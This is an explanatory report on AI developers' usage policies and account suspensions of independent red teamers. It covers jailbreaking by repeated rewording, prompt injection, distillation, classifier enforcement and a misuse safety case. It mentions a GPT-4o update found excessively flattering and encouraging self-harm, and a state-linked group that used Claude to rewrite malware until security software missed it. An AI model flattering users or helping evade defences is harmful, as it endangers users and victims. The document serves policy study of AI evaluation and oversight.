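# Account suspensions of AI researchers and the role of open-weight models in independent testing

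## Why does testing an AI model usually require the developer's permission?

Most of the leading AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run only on servers that their developers control or authorise. An outsider who wants to test whether such a model will help with a crime, or give dangerous advice to someone in distress, has to use an account that is subject to the developer's rules and that the developer can close. Other models are released as files that anyone can download and run, so their developers have far less say over who tests them and how.

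A researcher might want to find out whether a model will write a convincing phishing email to a hospital's payroll office, which the developer's rules forbid. She first sends the request to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers. A classifier, an automated system that labels requests, outputs or accounts as suspicious or acceptable, may block the request before the model responds. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because it was trained to. If the model complies, a second classifier may block the answer. The developer can log the exchange, flag the account, and then suspend it temporarily or terminate it permanently. These measures, from trained refusals to account bans, are known as safeguards. Even a refusal is hard to interpret. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders struggle to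 tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface rejected the request.

Then she sends the same words to a model she has downloaded. Her own computer processes the request, and nobody else receives it. The model may still refuse, because the downloaded copy keeps the refusals its developer trained into it. But no outside filter applies unless she installs one, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. She has no account to lose, and her copy will keep working even if the developer takes down the download page.

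She still has to follow some rules. Some outputs are illegal to generate in some countries whatever the purpose, and a downloaded model usually comes with a licence. The developer may be able to revoke the licence, but it can't disable the copy on her machine. If she runs the same model on another company's server, she again has an account that the company can close.

### Weights, products and rules

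She downloaded the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and people use it through an app or an API, the interface that lets a program send requests to a hosted model and receive its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes more levels of access. The most restricted models are closed to all outsiders, followed by those with app-only access, API access, and APIs that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). Models with downloadable weights are more open, and the most open releases also include the training data and code.

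Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that, because their developers usually release the weights but keep back the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for training it. A tester who has only the weights can study what a model does in great detail, but has much less evidence about where a behaviour came from.

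A model also differs from the product around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines a model with filters, an interface and various tools. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe one model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside check. They want every finding to apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined. In the phishing test above, a researcher who uses the hosted chatbot tests the whole product and can't easily isolate the model. If she runs the model on her own machine, she can test it directly but learns nothing about the filters that protect the product's users.

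A developer's usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses. Its terms of service are the contract with the user, and they allow the developer to close an account for breaching the usage policy. Longpre and colleagues note that usage policies generally forbid some legal uses, so a researcher can lose her access without breaking any law.

Companies had less control over who studied older technologies. Search engines don't require an account, and many social media posts are public, although social media companies have also suspended and threatened researchers. Chatbots require accounts, and their outputs are private. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) makes the same comparison. A researcher can't learn much about a chatbot's failures by watching other people use it, so she mostly has to produce them herself.

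Testers call this work evaluation or red teaming. Evaluation is the broader term and covers any systematic test of a model's abilities, behaviour and risks. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. The term comes from security, where a red team is authorised to play the attacker. AI researchers now also use it for outsiders' tests of released systems, with or without the developer's consent. Much of the conflict over account suspensions comes from tests done without that consent.

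### Four kinds of tester

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by whether the tester works in-house, under contract, or without a contract. They acknowledge that some cases don't fit clearly into one category. Government institutes are different enough to need a separate category.

The developer's staff have the most access to a model, including its weights, training data, logs and versions that the public never gets. Their employer decides what they test and what it publishes. Outsiders can rarely check the results because, according to Stanford HAI, companies do not release evaluations that others could reproduce.

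Hired evaluators are outside organisations that a developer selects, such as the nonprofit METR or Apollo Research. The word "hired" is slightly loose, since OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors payment or subsidised use of its models, but that some decline. It also says that no payment depends on the result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently these evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Their access has since grown considerably. OpenAI has given assessors early versions, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access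 to their most capable internal models.

In the autumn of 2026, some evaluators began working inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six of its people working within OpenAI for four months, with access limited to the questions they were studying. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's arrangement but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

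Contracts limit what these evaluators can disclose. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo's newer terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such limits can matter. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could disclose that Anthropic had cut material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust.

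A developer could also narrow an evaluator's access partway through a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before the review begins, partly so that the company can't restrict them once the evaluator starts to follow up on something worrying. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter which asks that evaluators accept no reward that depends on their findings and that they keep full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with a company's right to redact.

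Government institutes can get access that ordinary customers don't have. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes among the bodies it had worked with on testing. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models' hacking ability with the cyber classifiers off and internet access on, to measure the models' full capabilities. Such deep access also carries risks, and OpenAI later listed that exercise among incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluations.

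An institute does not risk an account ban the way a customer does, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model. Institutes also play very different roles in testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three joint exercises by an international network of these bodies and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not indicate that it ran a model itself.

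Independent researchers are academics, journalists, artists and others who test a model without the developer having employed, hired or selected them. On a closed model, they see roughly what a paying customer sees, which is their own requests and the model's answers. They are freer to publish than hired evaluators because they need nobody's approval. But the developer can end their work by closing their accounts, and the terms that Longpre and colleagues examined in 2024 allowed companies to do so without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The same group found that much outside red teaming focused on Llama models, in part because researchers could download them and test them on their own hardware without risking an account closure.

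Adan and colleagues consider evaluators independent only if they can use their own judgement, report their findings without undue influence, and have the means to repeat their tests and continue them over time. Few testers of closed models meet this standard. A hired evaluator may not be free to publish its findings, and an independent researcher may not be able to keep testing.

Laws are only beginning to change this. Kalkar and colleagues report that, starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits for catastrophic risk. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues write that, for now, independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

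### Why outsiders test at all

Developers employ capable safety teams, but outside researchers still help, partly by testing more broadly. Longpre and colleagues doubt that any company's team is large or varied enough to stand in for its users around the world, and they list flaws that outside researchers found after release. These include flaws involving languages with little training data, attacks that work by persuasion, and ways of training a model's safeguards away through the developer's own API. In-house teams might have found these flaws eventually, but companies had already judged the systems fit to release when outsiders found them. Longpre and Appel add that similar systems often share flaws, so a report about one company's model can be useful to its competitors.

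The more familiar argument is conflict of interest. A company has a reason to judge its own product favorably, and it can pick an outside examiner who is likely to do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that third-party evaluation can help validate developers' claims. The developers largely agree. OpenAI says outside assessment protects against self-confirmation, and Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety and so wants outsiders to examine the material and report on it. The disagreement is over who chooses the outsiders. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation may hesitate to publish findings that could jeopardize the next invitation, and Adan and colleagues treat that implicit pressure as a threat to independence even where no one censors anything.

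Models also change after release, and people use them in ways that nobody tried beforehand. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues recount that external evaluation then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to an earlier version. IT Brief New Zealand reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considers pre-deployment tests essential but has found that deployment reveals behaviour they miss. A test of one version is out of date once the next is released, which favours continued testing by many people over a single examination before launch.

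The GPT-4o case also counts in favour of closed models. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version because it ran on OpenAI's servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

### Why a good test can look like misuse

To learn whether a model will write a phishing email, a researcher has to ask it for one. If it refuses, she will reword the request, perhaps hundreds of times, because a safeguard that holds at first may fail on the fortieth attempt. A criminal who wanted the email would do much the same. Research is in good faith if the tester aims to improve safety and takes care to avoid harm. But the developer cannot tell from the text that reaches its servers why she wants the email or what she will do with it.

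Developers have reason to be cautious. If people could get the safeguards switched off just by claiming to do research, those with bad intentions would make that claim. Identity checks, monitoring and enforcement of the usage policy are also among the main protections that a hosted model has and a downloaded one lacks. Longpre and colleagues, who want more freedom for outside testing, concede in a shorter account of their proposal that the hard part is telling legitimate research from malicious use, but they think this is manageable with help from independent third parties.

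AI companies' rules prohibit some research that nearly everyone would want done. Stanford HAI observed in 2025 that these policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (bypass their safeguards), even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers often use the same account for their other work, so a suspension for even brief red teaming can disrupt unrelated projects.

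## What do usage policies forbid, and how are accounts suspended?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban "unsolicited safety testing" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. The next item on the list is "circumventing our safeguards". The policies define neither phrase. A later clause allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but it appears in a passage about training other models, and it may not protect a researcher whose benchmark measures how often a model helps with fraud.

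Other developers restrict much of the same work in different words. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, covers the Grok chatbot. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the five texts. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) combine the contract and the rules of use for its image generator.

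| Developer and date of text | Getting around safeguards | Extraction and rival models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Bans circumvention and "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans using outputs to train or grade substitutes for its models, and extracting protected reasoning | Case by case, for specific partners |
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Bans jailbreaking and prompt injection without prior authorisation | Bans training any AI model on outputs without prior authorisation | Prior authorisation; security research on systems whose owner agrees |
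| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Bans jailbreaking, "adversarial prompting" and prompt injection | Bans distilling, scraping, reverse engineering, unauthorised bots and building competitors | Official red team, or written consent |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Bans manipulating the model to get past safety filters | No clause in this policy; Google has separate terms for its services | Possible on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds |
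| Midjourney, 27 May 2026 | No specific clause, but bans shocking content | Bans automated tools, reverse engineering and competing products | None |

(Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email.)

The researcher with the phishing email can break these rules in two ways. If the model writes the email at her first request, she has generated content that Anthropic and Google both prohibit. If it refuses and she rewords the request until it complies, she has also bypassed a safeguard. The main clauses apply regardless of her purpose, so she needs an exception.

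Security researchers have a clearer exception than AI testers do. Anthropic lets them use Claude to probe computer systems that they own, that the owner has authorised them to test, or that fall within a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws). OpenAI similarly treats security work that could serve attack or defence as abuse if the user lacks authorisation. Anthropic's exception doesn't cover attacks on Claude itself, which require Anthropic's permission under another part of the policy.

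Google's policy has the broadest written exception. When Google introduced the wording, it mentioned academic and journalistic uses that might otherwise break its rules. However, the policy says only that Google "may" make exceptions and gives no way to apply for one, so a researcher might not find out whether her work is covered until Google objects. SpaceXSI's ban on "adversarial prompting" would cover most red teaming. An undated xAI enterprise agreement goes further and bars customers from using tools to "benchmark any Services", although newer terms may have replaced it.

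### Rules against copying a model

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Companies have reason enough to forbid it because it lets a developer acquire abilities that a competitor paid to create. OpenAI also objects on safety grounds, arguing that the copy can gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards.

A large evaluation can look a lot like distillation, because in both a script sends thousands of systematically varied prompts and stores every answer. Midjourney's ban on automated tools rules out both, so a researcher who wanted to check 5,000 images for racial stereotypes would have to request them by hand. SpaceXSI's ban on unauthorised bots and on "harvesting" outputs could also apply to an evaluation.

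OpenAI allows researchers to evaluate its models but forbids anyone to use the outputs to train a substitute, and the ban extends to labels, scores and rankings. A researcher who releases her transcripts so that others can check her work cannot stop a rival developer from training on them. She has probably not broken the rule herself, since it concerns material supplied for training, but a cautious university lawyer might advise her not to publish. Anthropic's rule covers training any AI model, whether or not it competes with Claude. Evaluators often train a small model to grade a large one's answers, and they would need Anthropic's authorisation to do that with Claude's outputs.

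Anthropic also enforces the ban with classifiers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 says the model's classifiers trigger on distillation attempts, among other things. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the company blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning. Researchers who study whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour have good cause to ask for that reasoning. Anthropic charges for some of these refusals even if the model produces no output, and says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks. It adds that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges, but it doesn't publish the rate. The rules as worded clearly cover some large evaluations, but Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate evaluations the classifiers have blocked.

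### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with automated detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, and says several can run at once. OpenAI also uses automated detection. Google may log a cloud customer's prompts if a classifier finds activity that needs investigating.

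The user may then see a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. If Anthropic believes that a user's prompts do break the policy, it warns the user. For API customers, it ties warnings to thresholds across the whole account, so one member's red teaming could count against everyone in a research group that shares an account.

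A researcher can't rely on getting a warning first. Under its policy, Anthropic "may" warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, in no fixed order. The wording now also lets the company act on less evidence. An earlier version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), allowed enforcement "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. The current text requires only that Anthropic suspect a possible violation. The change may just describe what the company already did, since a classifier's flag can only give grounds for suspicion.

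Google documents its enforcement process most fully. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human review, then notifies the user in the product or by email once it has confirmed a violation. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on Google's AI products or on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and files. OpenAI refers to "clear review processes", but its policy doesn't specify whether a person reviews a case before the company closes an account. Anthropic's help page mentions human investigation only for appeals.

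Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all accept appeals. Users banned by Anthropic must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. SpaceXSI's policy includes instructions for reporting other people's violations but no appeal procedure. Midjourney reserves the right to ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason". To contest a ban, a Midjourney user would have to go to arbitration in California and pay for their own lawyer.

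Midjourney also keeps the money for the current subscription period. Anthropic's appeals page doesn't cover refunds, and neither do the usage policies of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI. Data can matter more to a researcher than the fee, because the transcripts of her tests are her results. Anthropic lets banned users on its consumer plans export their data without contacting the company, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation, so a red teamer could lose the transcripts that led to the ban. The other four companies don't promise data recovery in their policies.

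### What bans do for safety

Bans make it harder to keep attempting a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate how much bans help prevent misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level.

Their hypothetical developer worries about novices who would need weeks of a model's help to cause large-scale harm. It trains the model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, pays for reports of jailbreaks and patches them every 24 hours. If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

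In this argument, every safeguard counts as a delay. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day if the model had no safeguards, and let E(r) be the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. A project that would take r/Q days without safeguards takes r/Q + E(r) days with them, for the same chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs 60 answers and would collect three a day without safeguards. The work would take 20 days. If blocked attempts and bans add 40 more, it takes 60, and anyone prepared to work for only a month gives up or fails.

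Clymer and colleagues calculate risk from the time attackers spend, using the formula R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt. Here a is the number of attempts each year, D is the damage a success would cause, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. In this model, bans lower p(t) because attackers spend more of their time regaining access, but bans don't change a or D.

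A ban sets a user back only by the effort of opening another account, so the developer in the example checks identities. For the same reason, Anthropic separately forbids users from getting around a ban with a different account. Without identity checks, each ban might add minutes to E(r) instead of days.

The example also contains a good argument against banning testers. In its main evaluation, instead of banning the red team, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team estimates that penalty by testing the identity checks separately. Clymer and colleagues explain that constant bans would leave the red team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. Independent researchers have to work under those conditions. The developer in the example also keeps testing after launch, possibly through a bug bounty, because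 the public will find attacks that its own team missed. If real developers ban outsiders who would have reported such attacks, they lose some of the evidence that this kind of safety case depends on.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It works best for harms that take many requests over days or weeks. If a single answer is enough to do serious damage, banning the user afterwards is too late, so the developer has to rely on refusals and filters.

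### Why most flags can be mistakes

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people trying to misuse it. A classifier catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will correctly flag 950 accounts, but it will also flag 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, which is about 10,000 accounts whose owners did nothing wrong. Even with error rates this low, only about 9% of the flags are correct.

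Now suppose another 2,000 accounts belong to good-faith testers. The error rate of 0.1% reflects ordinary users, who mostly ask about recipes, essays and spreadsheets. Testers send much the same text as misusers, so the classifier might flag 80% of them, or 1,600 people. A tester would then be 800 times as likely as an ordinary user to be flagged, and flagged testers would outnumber flagged misusers.

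A large evaluation can attract flags even if it is harmless. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, someone who sends 20 requests has about a 2% chance of being flagged, while an automated run of 10,000 requests would be flagged about ten times. Whether this leads to a ban depends on how the developer counts flags. A limit on the number of flags per account affects heavy users much more than a limit on the percentage of their requests that are flagged.

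Human review catches many of the mistaken flags on ordinary users. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent users flagged and uphold 95% of the correct flags, about 500 ordinary users and 900 misusers lose their accounts. Nearly two-thirds of the bans are then correct, but reviewers have to read through more than 10,000 accounts.

Review helps testers far less. A reviewer who sees only their transcripts would probably uphold most of the 1,600 flags. To do better, the reviewer would need to know who the tester is, how she planned the work and what she does with the outputs. Even then, a tester who bypassed a safeguard without permission has usually broken the policy, so the flag is correct under the company's rules and a more accurate classifier would still raise it.

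Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. For the same months of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. Part of the increase may come from a change in what was counted, since the 2026 page includes breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy.

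The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it became more willing to correct them. The success rate doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in 2026, and the users who never appealed may include both spammers who opened accounts in bulk and innocent people who gave up. Anthropic's totals also don't separate bans by reason or show how many of the users were researchers.

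### Limits short of a ban

A developer can also restrict an account without suspending it. Anthropic lists throttling and limiting access among its penalties, and its newest models switch to a weaker model on certain topics. In June 2026 the company briefly weakened a model's answers without telling the user, which was more troubling for researchers.

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card described limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots). Its examples were building the systems that feed data to a large model during training, linking many machines to train it, and designing specialised chips. Users would see when a safeguard intervened on cybersecurity, biology or distillation, but the limits on AI development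 would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi also quoted the part of the passage that explained the methods for weakening answers. Anthropic might change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it answered, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic had disclosed the practice publicly, on page 13 of a very long document, but would not notify users whose answers it weakened.

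AI researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that if the worry was that AI would speed up its own development, the leading lab should stop using its best model for frontier work and let everyone else have it.

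Anthropic changed the policy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted the company's admission that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", though he would have preferred it to drop this category of restriction. The changelog in Anthropic's system card records the change on 11 June. The company replaced the hidden limits with a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model, which is less capable.

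The restriction and Anthropic's reason for it remain. In the revised card, Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing its rivals, and its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. An outsider can't really tell how much each motive counted.

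By the autumn, the same kind of restriction covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The examples now on Anthropic's help page are linking machines for training, designing AI chips and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so a researcher could trigger one by uploading harmful prompts that she only wants sorted.

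Most safety testers would never have run into the hidden limit, because it concerned building large models rather than testing them. It would have mattered most to someone measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development, one of the abilities safety researchers most want to track. For example, she might set it 100 such tasks, of which it would solve 60 without the limit. If the limit affected half of the tasks and cut the success rate on those from 60% to 30%, she would record 45 successes and report that the model is less capable than it is.

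Running the test again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the limit affects the same kind of task every time. A larger sample would only make her more confident in the wrong number. She couldn't correct for the limit, because she wouldn't know which answers it had affected or by how much. If she compared Fable 5 with an older model that had no such limit, she might conclude that progress had stalled.

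If the switch is visible, she loses some data but isn't misled in this way. She can exclude the answers that came from Opus and report how many there were. The remaining tasks may not be typical, since the classifier removed the ones closest to what she wanted to measure, but readers can take that into account.

API users need to take a little more care, because a script that checks only whether a request went through could record a block as a wrong answer. Unless the customer has set up a fallback, Anthropic returns a technically successful response with a code giving the reason the model stopped. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the API labels both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal as a "refusal", but a further field identifies the classifier, so testers of these models, at least, can now record which kind of safeguard stopped them.

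## Which researchers have lost access, and why?

Only a handful of cases of researchers losing access to a closed model are public. OpenAI has confirmed one of them. In August 2026, it removed special cybersecurity permissions from some customers because of a fault in its own verification system. Nobody had accused these customers of anything. Most of the other complaints are based on statements by the people who lost access or by their colleagues.

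Anthropic banned some users over biological research it considered dangerous, and everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Anthropic took them offline in June 2026. The table includes both groups, which are easy to mistake for suspended testers.

| Case | Activity | Reason given | Outcome | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen, Midjourney, by March 2024 | Publishing near copies of copyrighted images | None | Three bans, nearly $300 lost | His own, repeated by his co-authors |
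| Unnamed users of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, by March 2024 | "Public interest research" | Unpublished | Suspended; what followed is unpublished | Named colleagues |
| Cybersecurity users, OpenAI, August 2026 | Mostly unstated | Technical fault | Told to reapply; some rejected | OpenAI for the loss, users for the rejections |
| One cybersecurity user, OpenAI, undated | Unstated | Lapsed paid plan | Rejected on reapplying | The user's own |
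| Users in five biology cases, Anthropic, reported September 2026 | Research with a possible weapons use | Risk of misuse | Banned | Anthropic's |
| All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Any | US government directive | Models offline for at least two weeks | Press reports of a public event |

### Reid Southen and Midjourney

Southen, an artist, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted pictures. He found that simple prompts could produce images nearly identical to the originals, even if the user didn't mean to copy anything. He told VentureBeat by email that Midjourney then banned him three times, which cost him almost $300. He said the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results.

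Longpre and colleagues describe the same events and add that Midjourney gave Southen no warning or justification. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so the paper isn't really an independent source.

The eight hours suggest that something Southen did led to the ban, but he ran his prompts and published the images close together, so the timing can't show which of the two was the cause. An automated filter might have reacted to a run of requests for famous pictures, or someone at the company might have reacted to the publicity. The later bans are easier to explain. Longpre and colleagues mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, so Midjourney may have recognised him by those details.

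Southen also said that Midjourney changed its terms shortly after the first ban to put the blame for infringing images on users. Longpre and colleagues describe the change as a penalty for this kind of research. But in the clause they quote, Midjourney threatens to recover its losses from anyone who knowingly infringes someone else's intellectual property. The clause doesn't mention research, though it could still cover a tester, since she knows what she is trying to get the generator to copy.

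Midjourney had a defensible reason to act against an account that was producing copies of protected work. It also had a commercial reason to remove someone who was collecting evidence of infringement. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell which one it acted on.

### The unnamed cases of 2024

Southen's is the only case that Longpre and colleagues describe. They wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the chatbot developer Inflection had all suspended the accounts of people doing public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers don't know how many researchers each company suspended, nor the dates, the prompts, the companies' reasons or the outcomes.

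The claim still deserves some weight because its authors work on red teaming, security and law, and they put their names to it. But they were also campaigning for protection against suspensions, and they acknowledge that their material came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They call the sample skewed because it leaves out people who never had access or who decided against doing such work.

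Their broadest claim is that researchers doing good-faith work have lost accounts without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. The only source they cite is an article by Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and elsewhere in the paper they report some evidence of an appeals process at Midjourney. This doesn't establish a pattern across four companies, because it covers only Southen's experience, and even he may have had a way to appeal.

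The same paper found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, although many researchers were nervous about red teaming its models. Presumably a lot of testing in those years broke OpenAI's rules without consequence. That makes the suspensions harder to interpret, because a suspended tester may have been doing the same things as others who kept their accounts.

### OpenAI's error in August 2026

Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI blocks fewer cybersecurity requests from approved users. Around 19 August 2026, users with one of the programme's access levels, Daybreak Blue, began to report on OpenAI's forum that their access had disappeared, in a thread titled *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had passed verification on 11 August. Another had kept access for one day, and a third for more than a month. They could still log in to ChatGPT, but the programme's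 page showed them the option to start verification, as if they had never applied. Several said they had received no notice.

Someone replying in the thread on OpenAI's behalf blamed a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users". OpenAI repeated this on its help page and added, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption."

It is less clear what the error was. According to the help page, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The fault may have let in people who should have failed, in which case OpenAI withdrew their approval once it noticed. Or it may have wiped out valid approvals, which is how the forum reply reads. The first explanation fits better with what OpenAI did next. It asked people to reapply under its current requirements rather than restoring their access, and warned that reapplying didn't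 guarantee approval. Some of the users who complained may therefore never have qualified, but if the second explanation is right, OpenAI shut out people it had already vetted.

Several of them had trouble reapplying. One user reported being rejected three times and then blocked from starting again. Another wrote that support staff had confirmed the technical fault and told them to reapply. When the new application failed, the user wrote, staff said they could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. A third posted technical output that listed their account as eligible even though the identity check had failed.

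OpenAI hasn't confirmed these stories, but its instructions make them plausible. It states that support staff can't override or explain a verification result, and that rejected applicants can't retry or appeal. It invited people who got stuck to reply to its email, but one user in the thread who had done so was still waiting for an answer. Because OpenAI does allow appeals against ChatGPT bans, someone who loses only this permission and fails the new check has less recourse than a banned customer, even if the original mistake was OpenAI's.

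Neither of OpenAI's statements gives the number of people affected, and the thread doesn't show how many of them got their access back. The posters had all lost access, but they said very little about their work. Some may have been testing AI by studying what the model could do. Others may have been security staff who used it to look for flaws in their employers' systems, which is the sort of task the programme exists for but isn't AI testing.

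A separate forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, rests on one person's word. The user says OpenAI removed their cybersecurity access only because their paid plan had lapsed. They say they then paid again but failed an identity check they had passed before. The error message they quote matches one in the August thread, which makes the story somewhat more credible but doesn't show why the check failed. If the story is accurate, an academic whose plan lapses between grants could lose access without anyone having looked at her research.

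### Bans that developers defend

Companies have also published cases, and some are hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse.

One of the cyberattack cases concerns a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, its operators used Claude to rewrite the code until the software no longer detected it. A security tester might ask for the same thing to check her own employer's defences. But this group also copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Claude had run some of the commands against the victims' systems, so Anthropic could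 see parts of the crime as well as the preparations. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

A tester who asks for a phishing email leaves no evidence of harm because she has no victims, but the same is true of a criminal who is still planning an attack. Providers can use evidence of harm to identify misuse, but they can't clear a researcher just because there is none, at least not early on.

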